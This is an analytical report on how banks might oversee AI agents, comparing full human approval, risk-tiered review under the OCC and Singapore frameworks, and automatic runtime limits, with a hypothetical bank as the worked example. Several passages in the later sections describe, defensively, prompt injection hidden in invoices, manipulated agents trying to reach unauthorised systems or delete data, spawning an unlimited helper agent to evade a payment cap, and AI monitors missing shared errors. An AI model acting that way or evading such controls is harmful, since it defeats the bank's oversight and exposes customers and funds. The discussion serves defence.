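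Sardine nevertheless reports times like these as a success. At a card company with millions of customers, sanctions reviews that used to take 5 to 20 minutes took about 30 seconds when the agent recommended clearing the customer. When the agent found a partial match and escalated the case, the review took only about a minute, although these should have been the harder cases. The figures are also hard to reconcile. At those speeds, the same staff could have handled about seven times as many reviews, even if each had previously taken only five minutes, but Sardine says they handled twice as many. Perhaps the staff spent the rest of their time on other work, or a typical review took longer than the headline figure.

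The staff time required looks quite different for Tarnbrook's other agents. Approving 300 supplier payments at three minutes each takes 15 hours, or about two people, which seems well worth it to check £2.4 million a day. Approving 5,000 account mismatches at one minute each takes 83 hours, or more than ten people, mostly to prevent £40 errors that the bank can reverse. So a great deal depends on which outputs a bank counts as "consequential". If it counts everything, its reviewers will spend much of their time on trivial items, but a bank that uses a narrow definition has already started to sort tasks by risk.

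### What happened to review at a software company

The best evidence on how well human approval works as the volume of output grows comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

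After ten months, output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without commenting. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

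He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI. These limits weaken any argument from the results that much of the old human review was unnecessary.

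Evidence from public code projects run by AI developers and other large organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes in these projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users of AI may account for most of the gap.

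Bank review resembles software review in that one party prepares work, another accepts or rejects it, and AI speeds up only the preparation. They differ in three important ways. First, a bank can set its payment software to block any payment that nobody has approved. The share of payments with an approval would then stay at 100%, and a decline in review would show up only in how carefully people looked, which is harder to see. Second, programmers can run automatic tests on a change and reverse it if it fails, whereas a bank often can't recall a payment. The third difference favours the bank. Developers with AI write more code, but Tarnbrook's alert agent doesn't create more alerts by working faster, because the monitoring software determines how many there are. Tarnbrook's reviewers would face the same pressure as code reviewers only if managers cut the number of reviewers, which is one of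 the main reasons to buy an agent.

Overloaded reviewers may also use AI themselves. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, suggest that a growing volume of pull requests may push people to use AI for review. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If Tarnbrook's reviewers asked a chatbot to summarise the agent's summaries, every approval would still carry a human name, but the review would lose much of the independence that the maker-checker rule requires.

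### Does approval cancel the saving?

Banks usually buy agents to save staff time, and critics argue that having staff approve every output uses up the time saved. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* reports that when AI only supports investigators, it raises their productivity by 15% to 20% and often brings no bottom-line benefit at scale. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* cites another McKinsey figure, that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's customer-service agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB uses that figure to argue that approval can undermine efficiency if banks apply it too broadly.

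Running an AI model is cheap compared with paying people, so human oversight would make up most of the running cost even if there were little of it. Its large share of the cost is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. A bank should compare the cost of oversight with what it used to pay staff to do the whole job.

On that comparison, approval preserves much of the saving. The Tribune reports that McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time in money-laundering investigations by more than 40%, and that it still wants people to assess the findings and take responsibility for the decisions. One large bank halved the time its credit officers spent on analysis. The gain is larger than 15% to 20%, presumably because these agents prepare the entire case, whereas the earlier tools helped with single tasks. If Tarnbrook's alerts took ten minutes each before the agent, a six-minute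 approval would reduce the work from 167 hours a day to 100 and free about eight people. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so its figures may overrepresent successes, but the reasoning is sound because most of the work in an investigation is collecting and writing up facts, which the agent does whether or not a person makes the decision.

### Approval as a probation stage

The other reply to the critics is that full approval is temporary. A new agent works under approval until it has earned some trust, and then the bank relaxes the control. McKinsey's *Banking and AI* predicts this course, with people in the loop at first and agents gaining autonomy over time. Sardine also recommends it, suggesting that once a compliance team has gained confidence in an agent, the team may let it decide some lower-risk alerts alone while an officer reviews a sample of those decisions.

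Probation is a sensible answer to the objection about cost, but it gives up the position that people should approve every consequential output. They would still do so for a new agent, but an established agent could have more freedom where the risk is low. Sardine is inconsistent on this point. It writes that a compliance officer must confirm every decision, but elsewhere that its system can approve legitimate transactions instantly and escalate only suspicious ones.

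The bigger problem is that banks have published so little about when probation should end. Sardine names no client that has moved an agent off full approval, and gives no accuracy level or number of cases that would justify doing so. Lloyds reports high accuracy from its fraud agents but still has staff make every final decision. The nearest thing to a published criterion is in The Tribune's account of McKinsey's work, where one bank required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency when it tested AI on customer onboarding. Those were minimum standards for an evaluation and would be far too low for ending approval. At 80% accuracy, Tarnbrook's alert agent would get 200 cases wrong every day. In the weakest of the published evaluations that McKinsey cites, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input.

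A bank therefore has to write its own criteria for ending probation, and should do so before the agent starts work. Otherwise probation is likely to end when managers get tired of the queue. A falling correction rate isn't enough, because it would be as ambiguous here as it is at Lloyds. Tarnbrook could have a second person investigate some alerts from scratch, without seeing the agent's recommendation, and end full approval for a type of alert only if the two sets of answers rarely differ. It should also restore full approval whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

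## The case for setting review frequency by the risk of the task

Supporters of risk-based review argue that because reviewers' time is scarce, banks should focus it on work where an error would do the most harm and be hardest to undo, and accept lighter checks elsewhere. For example, a person might approve every payment that an agent prepares but review only one in a hundred of its ledger corrections.

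Regulators were making a version of this argument before banks had many agents. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, compared AI in banks with the history of electronic trading. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he described three stages, in which the technology first supplies inputs to human decisions, then works alongside people as a co-pilot, and finally carries out its own decisions. Hsu thought the damage from weak controls rises steeply across these stages, and he wanted banks to have the right controls in place before moving to the next one.

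### What an hour of review is worth

Tarnbrook's figures show how much the value of a reviewer's time can vary. Suppose that 1% of each agent's items are wrong and that the reviewer catches every error. Suppose also that a bad credit memo costs the bank an average of £50,000, a tenth of the loan, and that the bank never recovers a wrong payment.

| Agent | Time per item | Errors found in an hour | Loss prevented in an hour |
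|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts credit memos | 15 minutes | 0.04 | £2,000 |
| Releases supplier payments | 3 minutes | 0.2 | £1,600 |
| Resolves account mismatches | 1 minute | 0.6 | £24 |
| Closes or escalates money-laundering alerts | 6 minutes | 0.1 | Hard to price |

The payments figure is too high if the bank recovers some of the money. But even if it recovered three-quarters, an hour spent reviewing payments would prevent £400 of losses, nearly 17 times as much as an hour spent reviewing mismatches. If a reviewer costs the bank £30 an hour, checking every mismatch saves money only when the agent's error rate is above 1.25%.

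The bank can't easily estimate the cost of criminal money that goes unreported, so it has good reason to rank uses in tiers instead of calculating an expected loss for each one. It can then put the alert agent in the same tier as the payment agent without having to estimate what a missed case costs.

### The OCC's framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC turned this idea into a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). The title is the term the federal government adopted for AI that autumn, so "super intelligence" (SI) here includes ordinary drafting tools. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no federal bank regulator had released a framework specifically for AI before.

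The main principle of risk-based review is that the intensity of a bank's controls, in the OCC's words, "could increase with the potential consequences of an SI agent's failure or misuse". Technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

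Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for rating a use of AI:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or on money
- how much the system does by itself
- how sensitive its data are
- whether anyone can explain its output
- where the system comes from

The sixth factor has a legal side. American lenders generally have to send rejected loan applicants an adverse action notice explaining why they were refused. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the rating depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for such a notice. A system's origin matters partly because a bank has less control over changes to a model it rents from a supplier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework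 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also mentions the breadth of a system's permissions and its dependence on other systems.

The OCC uses these factors to sort uses into four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. Legal 500 reports that Tier 1 includes AI that makes credit decisions in real time, while Tier 2 includes agents that contact customers on their own initiative and AI that assists an underwriter. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that autonomous payment bots are also in Tier 1.

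A bank that uses these tiers to set its review schedule could easily end up reasoning in a circle, because the tier depends partly on human oversight. Tarnbrook's payment agent would be in Tier 1 if it released payments by itself, but it might drop to Tier 2 if a person approved each one. If Tarnbrook then decided that a Tier 2 agent didn't need approval for every payment, the agent would be back in Tier 1. A bank can avoid this by rating each agent as if nobody reviewed its work, then using that rating to set the review schedule.

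### Reviewers who just click "approve"

The OCC's framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may choose the level of human involvement based on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work, and whether the bank can reverse the action.

High volume is a reason to oversee an agent more closely, because an agent that does 5,000 things a day can do more damage than one that does 50. But a person who has to approve 5,000 things a day will hardly look at any of them. Greenberg Traurig writes in the National Law Review that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight, as may monitoring that leaves a person too little time to intervene. High volume is therefore also a reason not to rely on individual approvals.

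The framework also covers the expertise, information and authority reviewers need, including the ability to reject, change or halt what the agent is doing. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that approval that is little more than clicking a button "will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight". PYMNTS goes further and reports that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. PYMNTS's wording is probably too strong, because the OCC wrote most of the framework in terms of what a bank "may" or "could" do.

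The OCC used AI to help with the framework itself and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Prior approval is the right choice for a public document from a bank regulator, because the OCC issues few of them and an error in one could mislead examiners across the country.

### What the framework means for banks

Banks don't have to follow the OCC's framework, which establishes no supervisory expectations. It is a resource for the OCC's examiners, who inspect national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Examiners are to adapt their work to the importance of each AI use and, for community banks, to the bank's size and complexity.

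Banks will probably read the framework closely anyway. Jones Day points out that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, and Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test and monitor their consequential uses of AI. A bank that expects examiners to sort AI uses into risk tiers has good reason to do the same.

### Singapore's approach

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on AI guidelines for financial firms. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact (the harm it could do to the firm, its customers or others), its complexity (how intricate or novel the technology is) and the firm's reliance on it (how much the firm lets the AI do without people). MindForge, a group of financial firms that MAS convened, has written a handbook to help firms apply this kind of risk management.

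The two regulators disagree about complexity, at least in their written guidance. MAS would count it as a factor in its own right, while the OCC plays down technical sophistication and asks whether anyone can explain the output. Both views have merit for setting review frequency. Impact determines how much harm an error does, but complexity affects how often errors happen and how hard they are for a reviewer to spot. A simple payment script usually fails in ways its programmers can predict, whereas an agent that writes a four-page credit memo could go wrong in hundreds of ways, and in some of them the memo will still read well.

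Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which covers all industries. It suggests checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments. The framework gives firms less help with actions that don't need approval, which for Tarnbrook make up most of the day's work.

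### From a tier to a frequency

An agent's risk tier alone doesn't give a bank enough information to decide how many items to review. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to each tier, so the bank has to set the number itself.

The most important missing fact is how long the bank has before an error becomes permanent. An agent that releases payments and one that decides on credit card applications would both be in Tier 1, but their errors become permanent at different speeds. A wrong payment might be gone within minutes, so checking a sample the next morning would mostly uncover money already lost. If the other agent wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank can still offer her the card a day or two later. Checking a sample of refusals daily could do some good, while a quarterly check would come after most applicants had gone elsewhere.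 Review should happen while the bank can still act on what it finds. If that period is too short for any later check, the bank needs prior approval or a limit on what the agent can do.

Volume and review time determine which review methods a bank can staff. Approving all 300 of Tarnbrook's supplier payments takes two people, but a bank with 30,000 would need nearly 200. Each error would do the same harm and the tier might be the same, but the second bank would have to find another method for most of its payments.

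The bank should also set a separate interval for reviewing the whole agent, based more on how fast the agent changes. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adjust the scope and frequency of its model risk work to how quickly a system changes, how unpredictable its outputs are, and how far it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating. Greenberg Traurig adds that consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent audits. A payment agent that runs on the same rules for three years may need its outputs checked every day but a full review only once a year. If a supplier updates a memo agent's model every six weeks, an annual review would cover perhaps one version in nine.

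### A schedule for Tarnbrook

The schedule below shows how Tarnbrook might set reviews by tier once its agents have finished probation. The tiers follow the OCC's published examples as far as possible, but the placements and frequencies are only illustrative.

| Agent | Tier, rated as if nobody reviewed it | Review of individual items | Review of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases supplier payments | 1 | A person approves all 300 a day before release | Every three months |
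| Closes or escalates money-laundering alerts | 1 | A person approves the closures that involve higher-risk customers, about 200 a day, and checks a random 100 of the rest within a day | Every three months |
| Drafts credit memos | 2 | The lending officer reads every memo; a second person rebuilds ten a week from the borrower's documents | Every six months |
| Resolves account mismatches | 3 | A person checks a random 50 a day | Once a year, with a monthly look at the corrections |

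Reviewing every payment the agent makes is easy to justify, because each one is large, the bank may never get the money back, and two people can check them all.

The credit memo agent resembles the OCC's example of AI-assisted underwriting. The lending officer has to read each memo anyway to decide on the loan, so the only work the schedule adds is rebuilding ten memos a week from scratch, which takes seven and a half hours at 45 minutes each. The rebuilds are meant to catch errors that the officer can't see by reading, such as a debt that the agent left out.

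The mismatch agent belongs in Tier 3. Each error does too little harm to put it in Tier 1 or 2, but it can't be in Tier 4 because it handles financial data and posts entries without human involvement.

The alert agent is the hard case. Suppose it escalates 100 of its 1,000 daily alerts to investigators and closes the other 900. Under this schedule, people review 300 of those closures and leave 600 unchecked. If 1% of the unchecked closures are wrong, the bank misses six cases a day. Checking all 600 would take 60 more hours a day, or seven and a half more people. Someone who believes in human approval of every consequential output would hire them, and it's not obvious that this would be a mistake. The case for the lighter schedule depends on closures for lower-risk customers being safer, which the bank can test with its random sample of 100. If the error rate in that sample matched the rate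 for higher-risk customers, Tarnbrook would have no good reason to treat the two groups differently.

In total, the schedule takes about 47 staff hours a day, or six people, on top of the lending officers' normal reading. Approving every payment, alert and mismatch would take 198 hours, or 25 people.

### When to change the schedule early

An agent can become riskier the day after its quarterly review. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when something material changes. Tarnbrook could write down in advance which events count and what it will do about them:

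| Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A supplier replaces the model behind the alert agent | Test the new version on old alerts with known answers, then approve every closure for two weeks |
| New prompt | Staff rewrite the agent's instructions to make credit memos shorter | Compare 20 memos under the old and new instructions, looking for missing facts |
| New tool or permission | The payment agent gains the ability to edit suppliers' bank details | Rate the agent again before it gets the permission |
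| More errors | Corrections in the daily sample of mismatches pass a limit that the bank chose beforehand | Check 200 a day until someone finds the cause |
| Incident | A payment goes to a fraudster | Stop all releases, find the cause, and check any other agent that uses the same model |

New permissions are probably the easiest of these to miss. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority, its access to customer information or its ability to execute transactions can materially alter the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank that re-rates agents only after model updates would miss some of the biggest changes. It would also miss new uses that staff find for an agent. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC as writing that a use approved for internal research "may warrant additional review" before it becomes customer-facing or relevant to decisions. If Tarnbrook's lending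 officers began to paste the memo agent's drafts into letters to borrowers, the agent would be the same, but an error in a memo would now reach a customer.

The bank also has to find out when a change has happened. The National Law Review article on the framework warns that a supplier may add AI features to an existing product without the bank appreciating the new risk. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material changes. A contract may not be enough, so Tarnbrook could also run the same 50 old alerts through the agent every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. If 48 of them usually stay the same and one morning only 35 do, something has probably changed, even if the supplier has reported no change.

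An agent's work can change without any change to the agent. A new kind of invoice fraud, for example, could make a reliable payment agent unreliable within a week, because the agent has never dealt with invoices like these. Institutions should carry out extra reviews when they learn of such a fraud, just as they should when they adopt a new model.

Approving every alert closure for two weeks would take 60 extra staff hours a day, which a bank with only the six reviewers in its normal schedule doesn't have. It would have to borrow staff, stop the agent, or quietly skip the extra review. Tarnbrook should therefore decide in advance whom it will borrow. It could also keep the old model version running until the new one has completed its two weeks of extra review, if the supplier allows it.

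### Small errors in large numbers

Critics can fairly object that a risk rating tends to be based on a single error. If the mismatch agent makes 100 errors a day at £40 each, they cost £4,000 a day, or £1 million over 250 working days. Tarnbrook would lose the same amount by sending an average supplier payment to the wrong account every other day, which would not be considered low-risk.

The OCC's framework only partly deals with this. Its factors for human involvement include the volume of work, and Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. But the OCC writes that it is not implying that banks must aggregate AI risk. A bank could therefore rate each of 40 small agents harmless and never assess the harm they could cause together. This matters especially if the agents share a model, since one bad update could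 affect all 40 at once.

The best reply is to rate an agent by the most it could lose before anyone reviews its work. If a faulty update made the mismatch agent wrong in every case, it would cost £200,000 a day. The bank would find out after about a day if it sampled daily, but could lose £1 million first if it sampled weekly. High volume is therefore a reason to sample often, even if each sample is small. Checking 50 entries every day takes the same time as checking 250 every Friday, but it would reveal a complete failure up to four working days sooner.

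Frequent sampling is much less effective at catching an error that affects only a few cases. A mistake in one of every 500 entries would cost £400 a day, and samples of 50 could easily miss it for a week or more. Tarnbrook might reasonably accept that delay for £40 errors, but not for wrongly closed alerts.

### Departments that rate their own agents

Whoever assigns an agent's risk tier also decides how much must be spent on reviewing it. If the lending department rates its own agent and pays for the reviewers, it has a financial incentive to rate the agent low-risk. It can do so without lying, because terms like "high impact" leave plenty of room for judgement and the OCC offers no formula to narrow it.

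Averaging the factors lets low scores on some offset high scores on others. Suppose Tarnbrook scores each of the seven factors from 1 to 4, where 4 is the riskiest. The payment agent gets 4 for consequences, reversibility, financial impact and autonomy, 2 for data, 1 for explainability because its job is simple, and 1 for origin because the bank built it. The average is about 2.9, which would put an agent that can lose £2.4 million a day in the second-highest tier. The RBI's draft guidance warned against this kind of offsetting.

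Using the worst score instead would be too strict, because every agent that reads sensitive customer files would be in the top tier, even if it only sorted letters. A reasonable compromise is to let a high score for consequences or reversibility set a minimum tier that no other factor can lower.

It would also help to use factual questions whose answers a colleague in another department can check, such as "Can the agent send money outside the bank?" and "Can we undo its actions tomorrow without anyone else's agreement?" People are more likely to argue over "Is the potential customer impact high?" The second-line risk function should challenge the ratings, but it is biased toward too much review because nobody in compliance gets blamed for that. If a bank puts every agent in Tier 1, it is back to approving everything.

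People who rate risk in good faith will still sometimes get it wrong, because they can only rate the harms they think of. Tarnbrook should review a small random sample of every agent's work, including agents in the lowest tier. If reviewers keep finding financially costly errors in a Tier 4 agent's work, that agent belongs in a higher-risk tier.

### Agents that do several jobs

Tarnbrook's table gives each agent a single tier, but the payment agent might read invoices, match them to orders, update suppliers' bank details and release payments. Reading an invoice harms nobody, while updating bank details is arguably more dangerous than releasing a payment, because one false update can send every later payment to a thief. If the bank puts the whole agent in Tier 1 and reviews everything it does, reviewers will spend hours on invoices. If the bank averages the risk across the four tasks, it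 will review the updates too little.

One solution is to rate the risk of each action instead of the agent as a whole. The OCC, as quoted by Mayer Brown, suggests that a statement of the agent's purpose may separate what it can do alone from what calls for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". Tarnbrook could let the agent read invoices without review, check a sample of its matches, have one person approve each payment, and have a second person phone the supplier before any change of bank details.

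This only works if the bank's software enforces the difference. An instruction in the prompt not to edit bank details is much weaker than a login without permission to edit them. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC also suggests stating an agent's boundaries so that the bank can test them, and treating activity outside them as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the payment agent updated a supplier's details correctly but without approval, Tarnbrook should still investigate.

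Rating actions separately can miss dangerous combinations. Reading a customer's file is fairly harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that can do both can send the file to a stranger. A fraudster might cause this through prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as an invoice. So the bank also needs to consider the agent's full set of permissions, and give the agent a higher tier if two low-risk actions are high-risk together.

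Rating each agent's actions separately also means more paperwork. Four agents with six actions each need only 24 ratings, but 2,000 such agents would need 12,000. Most of these would be repeats, so a bank could rate each type of permission once and apply the rating to every agent that has it. Releasing money, for example, would be in Tier 1 whichever agent did it. Staff would then need to assess individually only the agents with unusual permissions or risky combinations of them.

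## The case for automatic limits, with people reviewing exceptions

Supporters of automatic limits want to control agents mainly through software restrictions, such as a login that can't edit bank details. People decide in advance what an agent may do, software enforces those limits, and reviewers see only what falls outside them.

The argument for automatic limits starts with the fact that agents work faster than people can check them. If Tarnbrook's mismatch agent spreads its 5,000 daily cases over eight hours, it finishes one about every six seconds, while a person needs a minute to check one. By the time a person noticed a wrong entry, the agent would have posted about ten more.

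This position overlaps with risk-based review, because a bank has to think about risk when it sets the limits. But under the risk-based schedule for Tarnbrook, a person approves all 300 supplier payments, whereas under automatic limits a payment goes out without anyone seeing it unless it breaks a rule.

Alexander reported in May 2026 that Bank of England and FSB executives put overall accountability ahead of a human in the loop. Their view weakens the case for having a person approve everything and gives some support to automatic limits, but only if the limits work. If they fail overnight, the bank will still lose the money, even though it knows who was responsible for setting them.

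### Singapore's SAFR framework

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Singapore. On 3 July 2026 the country's financial regulator, MAS, joined banks and fintechs in publishing a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working, not when the bank is testing or approving it. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the premise is that agents increasingly work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", so firms need real-time safeguards that keep agents within mandates, policies and risk boundaries set beforehand.

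According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR's three parts cover what the agent has authority to do, how the firm assesses each proposed action before it happens, and what records the firm keeps so that it can review the action and correct any unintended results. The assessment also determines when to call in a person.

SAFR is for agents that take actions. Fintech News Singapore gives initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications as examples, and contrasts these agents with ones that only produce recommendations for people to review. SAFR would therefore cover three of Tarnbrook's four agents, but not its memo agent.

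A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes SAFR as a shift away from static oversight of models. A bank needs both yearly reviews and runtime checks. A yearly review might reveal that the payment agent often misreads invoices in euros, while a runtime check could stop one of the resulting payments the same day, even if nobody had noticed the pattern.

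SAFR isn't binding on banks in Singapore, although MAS's involvement makes it look more official than it is. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the framework as industry-developed, under an MAS initiative called BuildFin.ai. Baker McKenzie adds that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future rules.

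### One supplier payment, step by step

Suppose Tarnbrook owes a cleaning company £6,200. With invented limits, the payment might pass through SAFR's three parts as follows:

1. Before the agent starts work, the head of payments writes its mandate. The agent may pay suppliers on an approved list, in pounds, up to £20,000 at a time, against an invoice that matches an order.
2. The agent reads the cleaning company's invoice and proposes the payment. It can't send money itself, so it submits a request to separate control software.
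3. The control software compares the request with the mandate. The supplier is on the list and the amount is under £20,000. If either check had failed, the software would have refused the payment outright.
4. The software then looks for warning signs in the bank's own records. The invoice matches an order and nobody has paid it before, but the account number differs from the one on file. A changed account number is one of the triggers for human review, so the software holds the payment.
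5. A reviewer phones the cleaning company on the number in the bank's files, not the one on the invoice. The company confirms that it has changed banks, and she approves the payment.
6. The software records the request, the version of the mandate, the result of each check, and the reviewer's name and reason. Only then does it release the money.

The control software has to look up the facts itself. If it relied on the agent to report whether the account number had changed, an agent that had misread the invoice would report incorrectly and the payment would go through.

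It also matters that the software writes the record before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before writing the record, the bank would have a payment nobody could explain.

If the software held 12 of the day's 300 payments and each took ten minutes to resolve, the reviews would take two hours, compared with 15 hours for approving every payment. The reviewer could spend more than three times as long on each held payment, but she would not see the other 288.

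### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB's guidance comes closer to an international consensus than SAFR does, though it is also voluntary. The FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final report on 15 October.

In the draft, the FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB listed several forms of oversight that a firm could combine. The one closest to automatic limits is "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy an agent gets and set its guardrails. The FSB intended it for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

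Another form on the list is "AI-in-the-loop", where AI monitors a system's performance and raises alerts for people to act on. The FSB thought this might become warranted as firms use AI in more places. For agents, it wrote that monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI" in some cases, while firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. This was one item on a long list that also included periodic spot checks by people, although The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* makes it sound like the main recommendation.

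The draft already gave firms the option of requiring human approval for high-risk actions, steps outside an agent's original scope, and transactions above a certain value. The FSB also suggested having two people authorise those large transactions, but it didn't specify the value.

The final report emphasizes human oversight more than the draft did. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story, reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. CNA's account of the changes doesn't mention AI monitoring, so the final report may well keep the draft's position on it.

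The FSB seems to have changed mostly its emphasis between the draft and the final version, from treating approval as one of many possible controls to treating it as something a firm should plan for. InfoCom reports that the final version ties the intensity of oversight to a use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, but the draft used the same five factors and already included approval checkpoints. The change is still useful, because a bank could have read the draft as permission to hand most of its monitoring to another AI system.

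According to CNA, the FSB said it strengthened the guidance because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA adds that a series of incidents in which AI systems got around their safeguards had made policymakers more concerned.

Respondents to the FSB's consultation included the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, welcomed the consultation and praised the FSB's leadership on the subject (GFMA, 2026).

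JPMorganChase favoured a "risk-based and scalable approach" and listed controls it was already adopting. They include giving each agent the least access it needs, enforcing limits while it runs, referring higher-risk actions to a person when they exceed set boundaries, and installing circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when something goes wrong. The bank wrote that these practices broadly match the FSB's draft. A large bank therefore seems comfortable with automatic limits and human approval beyond them, which is roughly the position the FSB reached.

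One of the more specific requests came from an individual, Ramasamy, who proposed "Action Authority Envelopes", software-enforced limits within which an agent may act alone. An agent would need a person's approval for anything outside its envelope, and any helper agents it starts would have to inherit that envelope. Otherwise, an agent with a £20,000 limit could start a second agent with no limit and have it make a larger payment.

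### Failures that nobody foresaw

Like all exception review, automatic limits catch only the failures that the people who wrote the rules foresaw. Tarnbrook might block payments to unapproved suppliers and payments above £20,000, then lose money when the agent pays an approved supplier £9,000 for work the supplier never finished. The invoice matches an order and the amount is normal, so no rule applies.

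Institutions can set automatic limits partly by listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. A list of permitted actions blocks everything else, including actions that nobody thought to forbid. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent's login doesn't allow it to delete files, the attempt will fail however the agent was manipulated.

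A bank can also cap its losses without knowing what will cause them. Suppose Tarnbrook's software lets the agent send no more than £20,000 a day in total to accounts that the bank has never paid before. The cap applies whether a thief hid instructions in an invoice, an employee helped him, or the agent misread a letter. The bank could still lose £20,000 in a day, but not £2.4 million.

These replies work well for payments and much less well for tasks that depend on judgement. An automatic limit cannot distinguish a wrongly closed money-laundering alert from a correctly closed one, because the agent had permission to close both and no money moved. It also cannot detect that a credit memo leaves out a debt. A person or a system has to examine the case itself to find unforeseen errors in such work.

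Attackers may also target the limits. The FSB's draft describes a library of scenarios that British financial firms use to test their defences. In one added in 2026, a criminal uses AI to bypass a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. With such an account, he could approve his own held payments, and the bank's records would show nothing wrong. Tarnbrook could make this harder by requiring approvers to use a physical security key issued by another department.

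### Using one AI to check another

A monitoring model can examine cases that simple limits can't assess. It might read each alert that the agent wants to close, check the customer's transactions and flag closures that seem wrong. It can review all 900 closures a day without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose 1% of the closures are wrong, or nine a day, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it misses 1.8 a day, or nine in a five-day week. Now suppose three of the nine daily errors come from a flaw that the agent and the monitor share, perhaps that both misread a certain kind of trade invoice. The monitor misses all three, plus 20% of the other six, which makes 4.2 a day, or 21 a week.

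Adding a second monitor doesn't help much if it has the same weakness:

| | Wrong closures missed in a week, no shared misunderstanding | Wrong closures missed in a week, one error in three shared |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 21 |
| Two monitors | about 2 | about 16 |

The table assumes that the monitors' other mistakes are unrelated, which overstates the benefit of a second monitor. Even so, two monitors that share a weakness miss more errors than a single monitor without that weakness.

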